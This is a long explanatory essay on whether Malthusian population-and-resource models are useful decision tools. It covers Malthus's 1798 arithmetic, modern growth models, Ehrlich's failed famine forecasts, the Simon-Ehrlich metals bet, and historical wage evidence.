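# Are Malthusian models bad decision tools? Simple extrapolation and complex systems in long-range forecasting

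## Malthus's argument and the two-variable model

In a Malthusian model, population growth presses on a limited resource, usually farmland, until living standards fall back or something stops the growth. The model is named after Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), an English clergyman and political economist. Economists use such models to explain why most people stayed poor for most of history, and campaigners and governments have used looser versions to warn of famine and shortage. People disagree about how useful these models are for making decisions, and they now have a similar dispute over trend lines in artificial intelligence.

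The usual objection to Malthusian models is about their usefulness more than their truth. A model of population and resources leaves out nearly everything else that determines how many people a country can feed, and how well, so anyone who bases an expensive decision on those two variables is choosing badly. Michael Shermer makes a version of this argument in Scientific American's *Why Malthus Is Still Wrong*, under the line that Malthus "makes for bad science policy". Shermer still ranks the theory among the ten most consequential ideas in the history of science, because it gave Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace the idea of competition for scarce resources, which drives natural selection.

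### The argument of 1798

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, first published in 1798, Malthus started from a growth rate he thought he could observe. The population of the United States, where land was plentiful and people married early, had doubled in twenty-five years. He took this as the rule for a population "when unchecked", and added that the true maximum was probably higher, since no society had ever removed every obstacle to early marriage.

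For food he had no comparable observation. He granted that the best possible policy might double Britain's harvest in twenty-five years, and then supposed that every later period of twenty-five years would add the same amount again, an allowance he called "certainly far beyond the truth". Population multiplies, in other words, while food only adds. He put Britain's population at seven million, with just enough food to go round, and ran the two series forward:

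| Years from the start | Population if unchecked (millions) | Food enough for (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 |

After a century, 77 million people would have nothing to eat. For the whole earth, the 1798 text extends the calculation to two and a quarter centuries, when the ratio of population to food would be 512 to 10. The ratio of 256 to 9 after two centuries (eight doublings of population and eight equal additions to food) comes from the later text, as printed in the seventh edition of 1872.

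The American doubling in this calculation is at least based on a count of people, but the food series is a judgement about soil. In 1798 Malthus defended that judgement with little more than an appeal to common knowledge about land. In the later text he gives a proper reason, which is the part of his argument that modern economists kept. Once farmers have taken up all the fertile land, extra food has to come from improving land already farmed, and each round of improvement yields less than the one before.

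Malthus never expected Britain to have 77 million starving people, because people who cannot eat would die before their number grew that large. Something must keep the population near the level the food supply can support all along, and Malthus named two kinds of check. Adam Kucharski, a mathematical modeller, summarises them in Nautilus. Preventive checks lower the birth rate, for example when men who foresee hard times delay marriage, and positive checks raise the death rate through famine, disease, murder and war.

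The *Essay* also describes how the pressure works from year to year. Suppose the food that supported seven million people must now feed seven and a half or eight million. Labourers are plentiful, so wages fall while food prices rise, and the poor work harder for less. Fewer people marry, and the population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labour encourages farmers to hire more workers, break new ground and manure the old, until the food supply catches up. Then the population grows again and the cycle repeats. Malthus thought historians had missed this cycle because they wrote about the upper classes, and because money wages often stayed the same while prices rose, which hid the fall in what a wage could buy.

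Malthus's argument doesn't set a date for a collapse, though earlier writers had come closer to doing so. Robert Wallace, a Scottish minister, supposed that population would cause no difficulty until people had cultivated the whole earth like a garden. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and revolutionary, expected an eventual swing between good times and bad, in an era too distant to say much about. Malthus accepted Condorcet's description and disagreed only about the timing. He called the difficulty "imminent and immediate" and said the period when numbers outran subsistence "has long since arrived". He was describing a pressure that he believed had been acting on the poor for as long as there had been records. Kucharski instead treats the 112 million as a prediction that Britain failed to meet, writing of a "bleak prophecy, more than a century overdue".

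This does not clear him of error. He added that the misery "will for ever continue to exist" unless human beings changed physically, which is a clear prediction, though it has no date. By Kucharski's figures, Britain had about 35 million people in 1900, most of them well fed. Malthus's generous assumptions about harvests would have supported the same number after a century, although imported grain fed many of the actual 35 million. His claim about how those people would live was wrong.

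### The modern version and a worked example

Modern versions drop the two ratios. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, writes total output as Y = A × P^a × T^(1−a), where P is population, T is land, A is the level of technology and a is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by population and setting a at one half gives income per person:

y = A × √(T / P)

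Technology here means anything that increases output from the same land and labor. The square root gives labor diminishing returns. With 100 units of land and A equal to 1, 100 people produce 100 units, or one each. Another person adds only about half a unit, so the average falls below 1. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits* illustrates this with grain. When 200 farmers work a fixed area, they harvest 855 kilograms each, and every additional farmer lowers the average.

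The other half of the model is a rule for population, which grows while income is above some subsistence level, shrinks while income is below it, and is constant when the two are equal. If subsistence income is 1, population in the example settles at 100, because √(100/100) is 1. If A then doubles, income immediately rises to 2. Population grows, leaving less land per person, until income, now 2 × √(100/P), falls back to 1 at a population of 400. The country then has four times as many people, with the same income per person as before A doubled.

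How long the good years last depends on how quickly families respond. Quamrul Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, supply a rule for this. Adults spend a fixed share of their income on children and every child costs the same, so the number of surviving children per adult rises in step with income. If an income of 1 pays for exactly one child per adult, the example runs like this:

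| Generations after A doubles | Population | Income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 200 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 283 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 336 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 367 | 1.04 |
| In the long run | 400 | 1.00 |

Ashraf and Galor put A inside the power in their equation, so doubling technology only doubles the population. Income returns to its old level in both versions. A plague produces the same movement in reverse. If half of the original 100 people die, the survivors earn 1.41 each and have larger families, until the population is back to 100 and income is back to 1. Ashraf and Galor illustrate this with the Black Death, and they report the general pattern of denser but hardly richer populations in data for the years 1 to 1500.

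In the model, income settles at the level where births and deaths balance. This is called "subsistence" income, which is misleading because it need not mean near-starvation. Brad DeLong (2022), an economic historian, stresses that this level is not a natural constant. A society needs a higher income before its population grows if people marry late, many women stay celibate, raiders keep plundering it, or girls are fed only after boys.

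Suppose that while A doubles, marriage customs change so that population stands still at an income of 2. Population then stays at 100 and the income gain is permanent. The new technology alone would not have raised living standards permanently. The change in marriage customs is Malthus's preventive check in algebraic form.

Ashraf and Galor observe that these results follow from any model in which higher living standards make the population grow faster and a fixed supply of land makes each extra worker less productive. Most of the later debate about Malthus is about when these two conditions hold.

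Better technology can offset fixed land if it keeps improving. In the square-root formula, income per person grows at the rate of technology growth minus half the rate of population growth. The unchecked population in the *Essay* doubles every twenty-five years, or grows about 2.8 percent a year, so income per person would still rise if technology improved by more than about 1.4 percent a year. Malthus did not think this was possible. In Kremer's model, technology depends on population because more people means more inventors, so growth speeds up as the population gets larger (hyperbolic growth).

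The assumption about living standards is the more fragile one. Kremer notes that at high incomes the relation reverses, and population growth declines as people get richer. The trap then fails, because extra income no longer produces the extra people who would have used it up.

### Straight lines, exponentials and S-curves

Much of the dispute is about whether growth is linear or exponential. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, as Malthus assumed for food. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the doubling time stays constant, as he assumed for unchecked population. Any exponential eventually overtakes any straight line. Had Malthus allowed harvests to grow by ten times as much in every period, population would still have passed the food supply within 150 years. His conclusion holds however large the steps in food supply are, but it depends on those steps being equal.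 If food also grew exponentially, it could keep pace with population indefinitely.

Extrapolation extends a past pattern into the future without modelling what causes it. The *Essay* extrapolates from the American doubling rate, but it also gives a causal account of what would slow population growth. Later users often kept the extrapolation and dropped the causal account. In Edge's *Malthus was wrong*, The Economist's science editor recalls a youth when the world held three billion people and the population curves in newspapers and television programmes rose relentlessly, because they "had only one, exponential, term".

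The editor goes on to say that a real population follows a logistic curve, a sigmoid, or S-shape, that starts out like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. The Belgian mathematician Pierre Verhulst wrote it down in 1838. An exponential grows by r × N in each period, where N is the population and r is the growth rate. Verhulst multiplied this by the braking factor (1 − N/K), where K is the carrying capacity, the largest population that an environment can support indefinitely under stated assumptions. When N is a tenth of K, the population still grows at nine tenths of r, a difference too small to detect with a rough census.

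Sigmoids are hard to use for forecasting because the early part of the curve gives little information about the height of the ceiling. Kucharski reports that Verhulst fitted the curve to Belgian records and got a maximum population of 6.6 million. Two years later Verhulst tried a slightly different brake on growth, which matched the same records equally well, and got 9.4 million. Belgium had about 11 million people when Kucharski was writing. In the 1920s the American biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed rediscovered the curve, found that it fitted the United States census from 1790 to 1910 very closely, and estimated a limit of about 200 million, which the country passed in 1968.

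The two-variable model shows why. In the worked example, the carrying capacity K rose from 100 to 400 when technology A doubled. A fitted sigmoid with one fixed K assumes that A will stay constant.

Knowing that a curve will level off also leaves the cause unknown. Famine would flatten a population curve, and so would a general preference for two children. The two would look alike on a chart, but only the preference for two children would have surprised Malthus.

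### Projections, forecasts and complex systems

A projection works out what would follow if stated assumptions held, while a forecast states what will happen. Malthus's figure of 112 million Britons is a projection, because he stated the condition behind it and denied that the condition had ever held anywhere. The main point about the growth claim in Econlib's *What Malthus Missed, and Attacks on Individualists* is that population would grow exponentially if there were no impediments, and that Malthus knew there were. His sentence about misery continuing for ever is a forecast. The fact that Britain never reached 112 million therefore does not refute the projection. Defenders of Malthus still have to justify the forecast, which the projection's "if" does not cover.

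The distinction between a projection and a forecast is hard to maintain in practice. A minister who receives a chart wants to know what will happen. A projection on an official page looks just like a forecast, and its conditions are stated only in the text.

Critics also say that human societies are complex systems, made of many interacting parts whose feedback and adaptation can change the system's own trends. The Malthusian model has exactly one feedback loop, a chain of causes through which a change in a quantity ends up strengthening or weakening that change. Population growth leaves less land per person, which lowers income, so fewer children survive and growth slows. The ancient historian Bret Devereaux, in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), lists other processes at work in farming societies well before modern industry. Trade let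 regions specialise, and mills and draught animals accumulated. Some rulers took more from peasants than others did, and crowding and trade routes spread epidemics that were only loosely connected with hunger.

Several of these affect the carrying capacity itself. The mathematician Joel Cohen, whom Kucharski quotes, pointed out in 1995 that additional people may raise it by clearing fields, digging canals and discovering antibiotics, or lower it by felling forests and wearing away topsoil.

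If a society is a complex system, its trends may change, so a model that holds everything else fixed should have wide error bars. But complexity alone doesn't show which way the trends will change. It is as good a reason to doubt a cheerful extrapolation of rising harvests as a gloomy one of rising population. To show that the gloomy forecast is too gloomy, a critic has to name the missing cause and say which way it would change the forecast.

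### Accuracy and usefulness

Whether a Malthusian model is accurate and whether it helps people choose well are separate questions, but both sides conflate them. Malthus put accuracy first. Steven Shapin's review *Malthus*, in the *London Review of Books*, quotes him: "The first business of philosophy is to account for things as they are." Devereaux thinks Malthus's theory is inaccurate because nearly all its premises are at least a little off, but still calls it "Usefully wrong, but wrong."

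A decision tool is a model that people judge by the choices it leads to, not only by its accuracy. A wrong forecast can be good in this sense if it prompts a cheap precaution. The Malthusian model illustrates the less familiar opposite case, because it can be right about the long run and useless, or worse, for anyone alive. In the worked example, income is still 41 percent above subsistence a generation after the invention, even assuming that the population can double in a generation. Kremer's estimates have world population growing by about a third of one percent a year in the early eighteenth century. At that rate, the population would take more than four hundred years to grow from 100 to 400. Devereaux argues that this slowness is the rule, and that new technology, plague or invasion usually arrived before a society reached its ceiling. A ruler who declined to build an aqueduct because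 the model correctly predicted that its benefits would vanish "in the long run" would have deprived about fifteen generations of clean water.

Malthus used the model to judge policies. He argued against the English Poor Laws, which gave relief to needy families according to the number of their children. In the chapter on Condorcet, he opposed a proposed fund, similar to social insurance, that would support the old, widows and orphans partly from people's own savings. One of his objections was that it would weaken the incentive to work, but his greater objection came from the model. If every man were "sure of a comfortable provision for his family", he wrote, almost every man would have a family, and population would quickly outgrow the food supply.

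That verdict requires much more than limited land. It also requires that security would soon lead people to have much larger families. A reader could accept everything Malthus believed about the wages of medieval labourers and still doubt this, and Kremer's remark about high incomes suggests that in rich countries the doubt would have been right. The two possible mistakes also had unequal consequences. If a fund had raised the birth rate, the increase would have appeared in the parish registers within a few years, and a government could then have changed the terms. Refusing the fund immediately left the widows without its support, and produced no evidence about whether the refusal had been necessary.

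## The case that population-and-resource models mislead decision-makers

Malthus judged the widows' fund with a model that contained little besides people and land. A government cannot create much land, and without force it can change the size of its population only slowly. But it can quickly pay for better seed, open schools and clinics, import grain, or give hungry people money to buy it. A two-variable model includes none of these measures, so an official who relies on such a model will tend to undervalue them. In *The Population Bomb*, the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich (1968) recognised only two kinds of solution to the population problem, a lower birth rate or a higher death rate. He argued that growing more food and sharing it better would bring only "a stay of execution" without population control.

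### What the two variables leave out

The best-known omission from these models is new farming techniques. India's population grew from 548 million in 1971 to 683 million in 1981, according to The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India*. With technology (A) held fixed, the formula y = A × √(T / P) predicts a fall of about 10 percent in income per person over that period. A 12 percent rise in A, slightly more than 1 percent a year, would have offset it. Farmers who used new varieties, irrigation and fertiliser could achieve much larger gains, growing three times as much wheat or twice as much rice on the same land.

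The economist Julian Simon, Ehrlich's best-known opponent, went further and called people the ultimate resource, as EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published* reports. On this view A depends on P, as it does in Kremer's model, but not only because a larger population has more inventors. Finding a better seed costs the same whether it will feed ten million people or a billion, so a larger population can afford more research. It also supports more specialised trades. A thousand people with every textbook in the world could not staff a tractor factory and the steelworks and oil wells that supply it.

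Simon took this too far. According to *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (Kovarik, 2026), he held that the Earth had infinite capacity to provide materials. But additional people raise A only if they get enough food and schooling to invent something, and even then they may not raise it fast enough.

Prices change the resource side of the model. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, so users waste less and switch to substitutes, while mining companies look for new deposits and work poorer ones. Suppose a country has 100 tonnes of a metal and uses 2 tonnes this year. If use grows by 2 percent a year along with population, the metal runs out in 35 years. If a rising price makes users cut back by 3 percent a year instead, total use never exceeds about 67 tonnes, and a third of the metal stays in the ground. Rising prices have this effect only on things that somebody owns and sells. Nobody pays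 for taking fish from the open ocean or putting smoke into the air, so prices don't protect the fish or the air.

The model's rule for population is a bigger weakness. In a Malthusian model, better-off people have more surviving children. Ehrlich knew that the opposite had happened in industrial countries, which he explained by saying that "people just wanted to have fewer children". He saw "no sign" of the same change in poor countries, yet his own example from Colombia shows why it was likely. Before modern medicine, a Colombian woman who went through ten pregnancies could expect two or three of the children to reach adulthood. Afterwards, seven or eight did. Ehrlich held the ten pregnancies constant, but parents who still wanted two or three surviving children would need only three or four pregnancies.

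Population grows quickly when survival improves before parents change their habits, and growth slows once they do. Ehrlich even cited a doctor who described Colombian mothers trying to limit their families with ineffective contraceptives and dangerous abortions, which is fairly good evidence that they wanted fewer children. The writer Stewart Brand told Retro Report that the population movement had assumed "people would just go on reproducing" until disaster came.

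Birth rates have fallen since the early 1970s. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* gives a fall from 6 births per mother in 1972 to about 2.9 in 2008. The 1972 figure fits poor countries better than the whole world, where the average was already below five and is now a little over two. By 2008 Ehrlich was crediting the decline to women's education and jobs, contraception and the cost of large families. Moss (2026) notes in *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful* that very low fertility in Singapore, China, South Korea and Japan has since led to policies meant to raise birth rates. Kremer noted that where fertility falls as income rises, the Malthusian trap fails even if land is still fixed.

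Trade weakens the idea that each country has a fixed T. Ehrlich counted most rich countries as already overpopulated because they could not grow enough food for themselves. Britain in 1900 was well fed on imported grain, but it was overpopulated by that criterion. Ehrlich answered that money is no use once there is no food for sale, which is right for the world as a whole. But he reported in the same chapter that the rich countries produced large grain surpluses in 1968 that they could not sell.

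Ehrlich thought that the world's food, divided equally, would provide just enough calories for everyone, but hungry people could not afford an equal share. The number of people who starve therefore depends on who can pay as well as on the size of the harvest. Suppose ten people need one sack of grain each and the harvest is ten sacks. If two of them are rich enough to buy a second sack for their animals, two others get nothing, although food per person hasn't changed. A Malthusian forecast that leaves out who can pay can therefore be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic. Taking this into account also suggests different remedies, such as wages, cash or cheap grain. India's government, for example, bought grain, kept reserves and sold subsidised food to poor households.

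### Knowledge that nobody has yet

If the philosopher Karl Popper was right, adding variables such as technology, prices and fertility to the model cannot fully repair it. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* quotes his argument, from the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), that nobody can predict the course of human history because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and no scientific method can predict that growth.

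Popper thought the second step was decisive, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. In 1900, nobody could make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air on an industrial scale. A forecaster might have hoped for such a process, but could not have known its cost, its yield or when it would arrive. A model that holds knowledge fixed is therefore wrong by an amount its user cannot know or correct for, which is worse than a known bias.

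Popper himself limited the claim to the parts of history that new knowledge affects, and he allowed predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. The essay uses the argument against longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future should be a leading moral priority. It separates physical laws, which always hold, from trends, which stop, and says that *The Population Bomb* and other Malthusian works extrapolated trends as if they were laws. It responds to Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, among others. Daniel objected that economic and technological development are also unpredictable in Popper's sense, yet nobody concludes that planning is pointless. Decisions need reasonable estimates of the odds, which Popper's argument doesn't rule out.

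Population is a good case for Daniel's side, because people can forecast it a decade or two ahead mostly from what they already know. Most of the women who will give birth in the next fifteen years are already alive, and a census can count them. Ehrlich pointed out that over 40 percent of people in poor countries were under fifteen, and he expected a baby boom when they grew up. India's growth between 1971 and 1981 implies a doubling time of about 31 years, within the 20 to 35 years he gave for poor countries. He estimated that the world's population would double in about 35 years, and it took a little over forty.

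Ehrlich forecast population fairly well for a decade or two but got the famines wrong. Harvests and food supplies depended on new techniques and government policy, and this is where Popper's argument that nobody can predict future knowledge applies. Simon's confidence in ingenuity is open to the same objection as Ehrlich's despair, because nobody can promise techniques that nobody can foresee. The past pace of invention is evidence about the odds of further invention, but it is also a trend that could stop.

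### *The Population Bomb* against the record

Ehrlich's book opens with a taxi ride through a crowded Delhi slum on a hot night, which gave him what he called an emotional understanding of the population explosion. The scene leaves out migration. Delhi had 4.4 million people by 1975, 50 percent more than a decade before, according to Smithsonian's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. Sunita Narain, who runs a Delhi think tank, attributes the overwhelming majority of the increase to migrants seeking work in new factories. That is probably too strong, since growth at the national rate would account for about half of it. Still, Delhi was growing twice as fast as India because people were moving there, and a lower birth rate would have done little to slow that migration within ten years.

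Ehrlich properly labelled some of the book's most startling numbers as projections. He wrote that Calcutta would have 66 million people in 2000 if current trends continued, "which they cannot". His famine forecasts have no such condition. In the revised text he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s "in spite of any crash programs", including at least ten million in every year of the 1970s, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. The Pulitzer Center also cites a later forecast that 65 million of the dead would be Americans. These forecasts include dates and magnitudes, so readers can check them.

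| What Ehrlich wrote | What happened |
|---|---|
| The world death rate will rise substantially | It fell from 13 deaths per 1,000 people in 1965–74 to 10 in 1985–90 |
| Food production in poor countries falls further behind population every year | Calories per person worldwide rose 24 percent while world population more than doubled |
| Poor countries show no sign of moving to slower population growth | Births per mother fell from 6 in 1972 to about 2.9 in 2008 |
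| World population will double in about 35 years at the current rate | It took a little over 40 years |

The figures for death rates and calories come from Wikipedia's article on *The Population Bomb*. The calorie figure is a world average, so it doesn't show how much the poorest people ate.

Deaths from hunger are harder to check. The United Nations keeps no official count, and as Ehrlich pointed out, starving people usually die of a disease they are too weak to resist. Ethiopia's famine in the mid-1980s killed several hundred thousand people during a civil war, but no famine in those two decades came near the forecast scale. In 2009 Ehrlich suggested that between 200 and 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. That total is close to the original forecast, but it covers four decades and averages roughly five to seven million deaths a year. The book had cited an estimate that 10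 to 20 million people would starve in the year it was discussing. By these numbers, hunger killed fewer people per year on average after the warning than before it, although the population had nearly doubled by 2009.

Relying on two variables led Ehrlich to misjudge the direction of change as well as its timing, and he had already ruled out the kind of measures that helped. India's government tried coercion. It carried out more than six million sterilisations in 1976 alone, but the population still grew by about a quarter that decade, and the country did not run out of food.

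### The verdicts of 2026

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. The favourable tributes mostly judged him on things other than his predictions. Stanford's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) is mostly about his research, especially the 1964 paper with Peter Raven on how plants and the insects that eat them shape each other's evolution. It mentions the dire predictions without discussing whether they came true. Seager's *President's Note, June 2026* (2026), written for Population Connection, which Ehrlich co-founded, praised his commitment to sounding alarms. In Resilience's *Paul Ehrlich* (2026), an environmental writer recalled deciding with his wife not to have children after reading the book, which is evidence of how persuasive Ehrlich was but not of whether he was right.

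Kovarik's assessment is more mixed. It describes the warnings as overstated but plausible at the time, because senior scientists such as the oceanographer Roger Revelle had issued similar ones. The *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) in *Nature* comes closest to the critics' main point. It calls Ehrlich one of the century's most influential scientists, but faults his emphasis on population growth "at the expense of other factors" and connects that emphasis to oppressive policies.

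Hostile critics objected to the tributes as well as to Ehrlich himself. In December, Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, attacked a retrospective in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that gave the book one paragraph and put the words "failed predictions" in quotation marks. Demsas did credit Ehrlich with being specific enough to be proved wrong. The title is an overstatement, because his work on butterflies stands and his forecast of population growth was not far off.

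Ehrlich never accepted the criticism of *The Population Bomb*. *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009) said the book's basic message had become even more important, and he called the book "way too optimistic" in view of climate change and pollution. He may be right about those dangers, but a government that had spent the 1970s preparing for mass famine on his advice would have been no better prepared for greenhouse gases.

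### The wager over five metals

Critics of Malthusian models cite a bet about metal prices at least as often as they cite the predicted famines that did not happen. As the environmental scientist Donella Meadows describes it, Simon let anyone who believed that resources were running out pick a resource and a future date, and promised to pay if its price had gone up by then. Ehrlich accepted in 1980 with the physicists John Harte and John Holdren. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper, $1,000 in all. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more ten years later, after inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

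The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, and the real prices of all five metals fell. The basket lost more than half its real value, so in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Textbooks and newspaper columns have repeated the story ever since, often as proof that scarcity is no problem. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) reran the bet from every possible starting year, using US Geological Survey prices for the five metals from 1900 to 2008. They put equal amounts of money into each metal and adjusted for inflation. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of the 99 ten-year bets, with an average gain of 12.8 percent across all of them. Over 25 years he would have won 59.5 percent of 84 bets. The decade he bet on was one of the 15 worst in the data for his side.

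The starting date explains much of Simon's luck. Commodity prices had soared during the 1970s, as the investor Paul Kedrosky noted in a passage quoted in Giberson's *Simon V. Ehrlich, Again*. Emmett and Grabowski's *Better lucky than good* treats the bet as a short sale, a trade that profits when prices fall. Such a trade is most likely to pay off when it starts near a peak. Simon would have done worse with later starting dates. A tally in Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010) has him winning eight of the ten bets that began in the 1980s, four of those from the 1990s, and none from the 2000s on the prices available by then.

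The figure of 61.6 percent also calls for caution because the 99 bets overlap heavily. A bet that started in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with one that started in 1951, so the data cover only about eleven separate decades. An earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite found that Simon would have won five of the twentieth century's ten decades, as well as a single bet over the whole century. Its data stopped before the price boom of the 2000s, which produced Ehrlich's best result, from 1998 to 2008. On this evidence, the odds in a ten-year bet on these metals are not far from even.

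Simon's win in his bet with Ehrlich over metal prices is only weak evidence against scarcity models. If a scarcity model implies that metal prices rise in seven decades out of ten, and a rival model implies five out of ten, Simon had a 30 percent chance of winning under the scarcity model and a 50 percent chance under the rival. Someone who started with no preference between the models should then favour the rival by 5 to 3, a modest shift. The famines Ehrlich predicted give critics much better evidence. He considered them nearly certain, so their absence counts heavily against his model.

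Price may also be the wrong thing to measure. Lawn (2010) argues in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* that prices show how scarce one resource is relative to others, so they can miss a general depletion of all of them. Cartels, recessions and speculation also move prices. Ehrlich said he would have preferred to bet on an environmental measure, which might have gone better for him. Meadows describes such a bet from the same year, in which the climate scientist James Hansen won $100 because 1990 set a temperature record. The loser said that Hansen had "lucked out" and that the result didn't change his opinion.

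Ehrlich and Simon discussed a rematch but never agreed on terms. Econlib (2008) argues that the main value of betting shows in how Ehrlich's claims changed during those negotiations. He had predicted mass starvation when no money was at stake, but when he had to name something to bet on, he offered predictions such as rising inequality.

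## The case for Malthus-style reasoning as a warning

Ehrlich was mostly wrong about dates and causes. People who still defend Malthus-style reasoning tend to concede that the dates were wrong but argue that it makes a good warning. They say that growth has to stop eventually and that most of history looks roughly the way Malthus described it. They add that alarms have sometimes prompted the inventions that made them seem unfounded, and that the disaster may be late.

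### Growth has to stop somewhere

No physical quantity can grow by a constant percentage forever on a planet of fixed size. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy showed how soon growing energy use would reach a limit. People use energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts (trillion watts), and the total has typically grown by 2 to 3 percent a year over the past century. Murphy used 2.3 percent because at that rate energy use grows tenfold every hundred years. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 173,000 terawatts, roughly 9,600 times what people use, so after about 400 years of such growth people would use as much power as the whole planet gets from the Sun.

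A bigger energy source would extend this growth for a surprisingly short time. If energy use kept growing at the same rate, people would need the Sun's entire output in 1,300 years. Heat would stop the growth long before that, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Murphy calculates that this heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in a little over 400 years. He uses these calculations to show that the growth rates of the past century can't last, not to predict what will happen.

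Hardly anyone disputes that. Even Devereaux calls the logic inescapable for anyone who accepts the premises and waits long enough. But the calculation gives only the latest date by which growth at one rate must end. At 1 percent a year, the 400 years become more than 900. Growth could also stop next decade for some unrelated reason, and Murphy notes that the growth of energy use seems to have been weakening for fifty years. A clerk in 1798 could have done a similar calculation for Britain's population, and it would have been sound but of no use to the government in predicting the next century.

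Murphy's figures also show how far away this particular ceiling is. A hundred times today's energy use would be about 1 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. To argue that a limit is close, a forecaster needs evidence about a particular resource and what could replace it. Murphy offers some evidence of this kind. He thinks it more realistic that energy use will peak within decades, because fossil fuels will run short and nobody has identified a new source of energy in fifty years. But this is an ordinary forecast and could be wrong like any other. Solar panels are not a new source in his sense, but they have become much cheaper over those fifty years.

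Murphy also argues that the economy can't keep growing for long once energy use stops growing. In his example, half of all spending goes on physical things when energy use levels off, and the economy still grows by 2.3 percent a year. Physical things would then take 5 percent of spending after a century and 0.5 percent after two. Murphy finds it ludicrous that food and energy could become almost free, since somebody could then buy up the whole supply and raise the price. This is weaker than the argument about sunlight, because total spending on food and energy stays about the same in his example and becomes a smaller share only as people get richer. Food's share of spending has already fallen a long way in rich countries, and nobody has bought up the supply.

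### Incomes before 1800

A warning deserves more attention if the mechanism behind it has operated before. Malthus claimed that his always had, and economists have since tested that claim with data he didn't have.

If Malthus was right, good land and good tools should have made a country more crowded and left its people no richer. Ashraf and Galor looked for this pattern across countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Because crowding may encourage invention, they needed a measure of technology that was not a result of population. They used the number of years since people in each country took up farming, reasoning that early farmers got a head start in writing, metalwork and cities. As a check, they used an earlier factor, the number of wild plants and animals in each region that people could have domesticated. They measured land by how much of it farmers could plough and how well its soil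 and climate suited crops.

Income estimates for 1500 were available for 31 countries. Among them, land that was 1 percent more productive went with 0.58 percent higher population density and only 0.04 percent higher income. A country with land twice as productive had about 50 percent more people per square kilometre, and they were about 3 percent richer, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A farming history that was 1 percent longer went with 1.34 percent higher density and 0.16 percent higher income. The 0.16 figure is imprecise, with a margin of error that extends to about 0.4, so countries that took up farming earlier may have been somewhat richer.

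The bigger problem is the population data, which come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), the economic historian Timothy Guinnane argues that for most countries the atlas's figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. The atlas gives Burma's population back to 400 BC, but the earliest evidence it cites is a count of houses in 1783. McEvedy and Jones also often inferred a country's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. If they gave well-farmed countries large populations for that reason, a statistical test will find that good farming goes with large populations even if it didn't. Guinnane can't show that Ashraf and Galor's result is wrong, because nobody has the correct figures. Their result is consistent with Malthus's theory but only weakly supports it.

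England has much better records. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, compared the real wages of unskilled building workers with population, decade by decade, from 1250 to 1870. Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved the population and wages rose a great deal. Then the population recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly what they had been in 1300. If English workers had become more productive over that period, wages in 1630 would have been higher. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600.

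The half of Malthus's mechanism in which population growth lowers wages was strong. One estimate comes from comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, before and after the Black Death, which killed people for reasons unrelated to changes in wages. A 1 percent larger population meant wages about 0.7 percent lower, so halving the population would raise wages by about 60 percent.

The other half of the mechanism, in which higher wages increase the population, was very weak. Doubling real income raised population growth per decade by only 3 to 6 percentage points, so after a plague the population took 116 to 354 years to recover half of its losses. The range depends mainly on whether labourers worked the same number of days a year throughout the period, which historians dispute. In Ashraf and Galor's version of the model, half of the proportional gain from a new technology can disappear in one generation,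 compared with roughly four to twelve generations in England.

Because the pull back towards the old wage is so weak, even slow productivity growth could keep wages well above it. In one version of the English model, productivity growth of 3 percent a decade eventually doubles the wage, which stays at that level for as long as the growth continues. Bouscasse and colleagues think this explains how ancient Greece, Song China and the Dutch Republic could have had long prosperous periods in a Malthusian world.

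Their estimates broadly support Malthus's account of his own lifetime. English productivity was rising in the eighteenth century, but real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 because the population was growing fast. They also show the mechanism weakening around the time he wrote. Before steam power, people got most of their energy from food, fodder and firewood, all of which need land. Coal supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales in 1700 and 92 percent in 1850. By 1860 land counted for less than half as much in production as it had before industrialisation, so each extra worker depressed wages much less.

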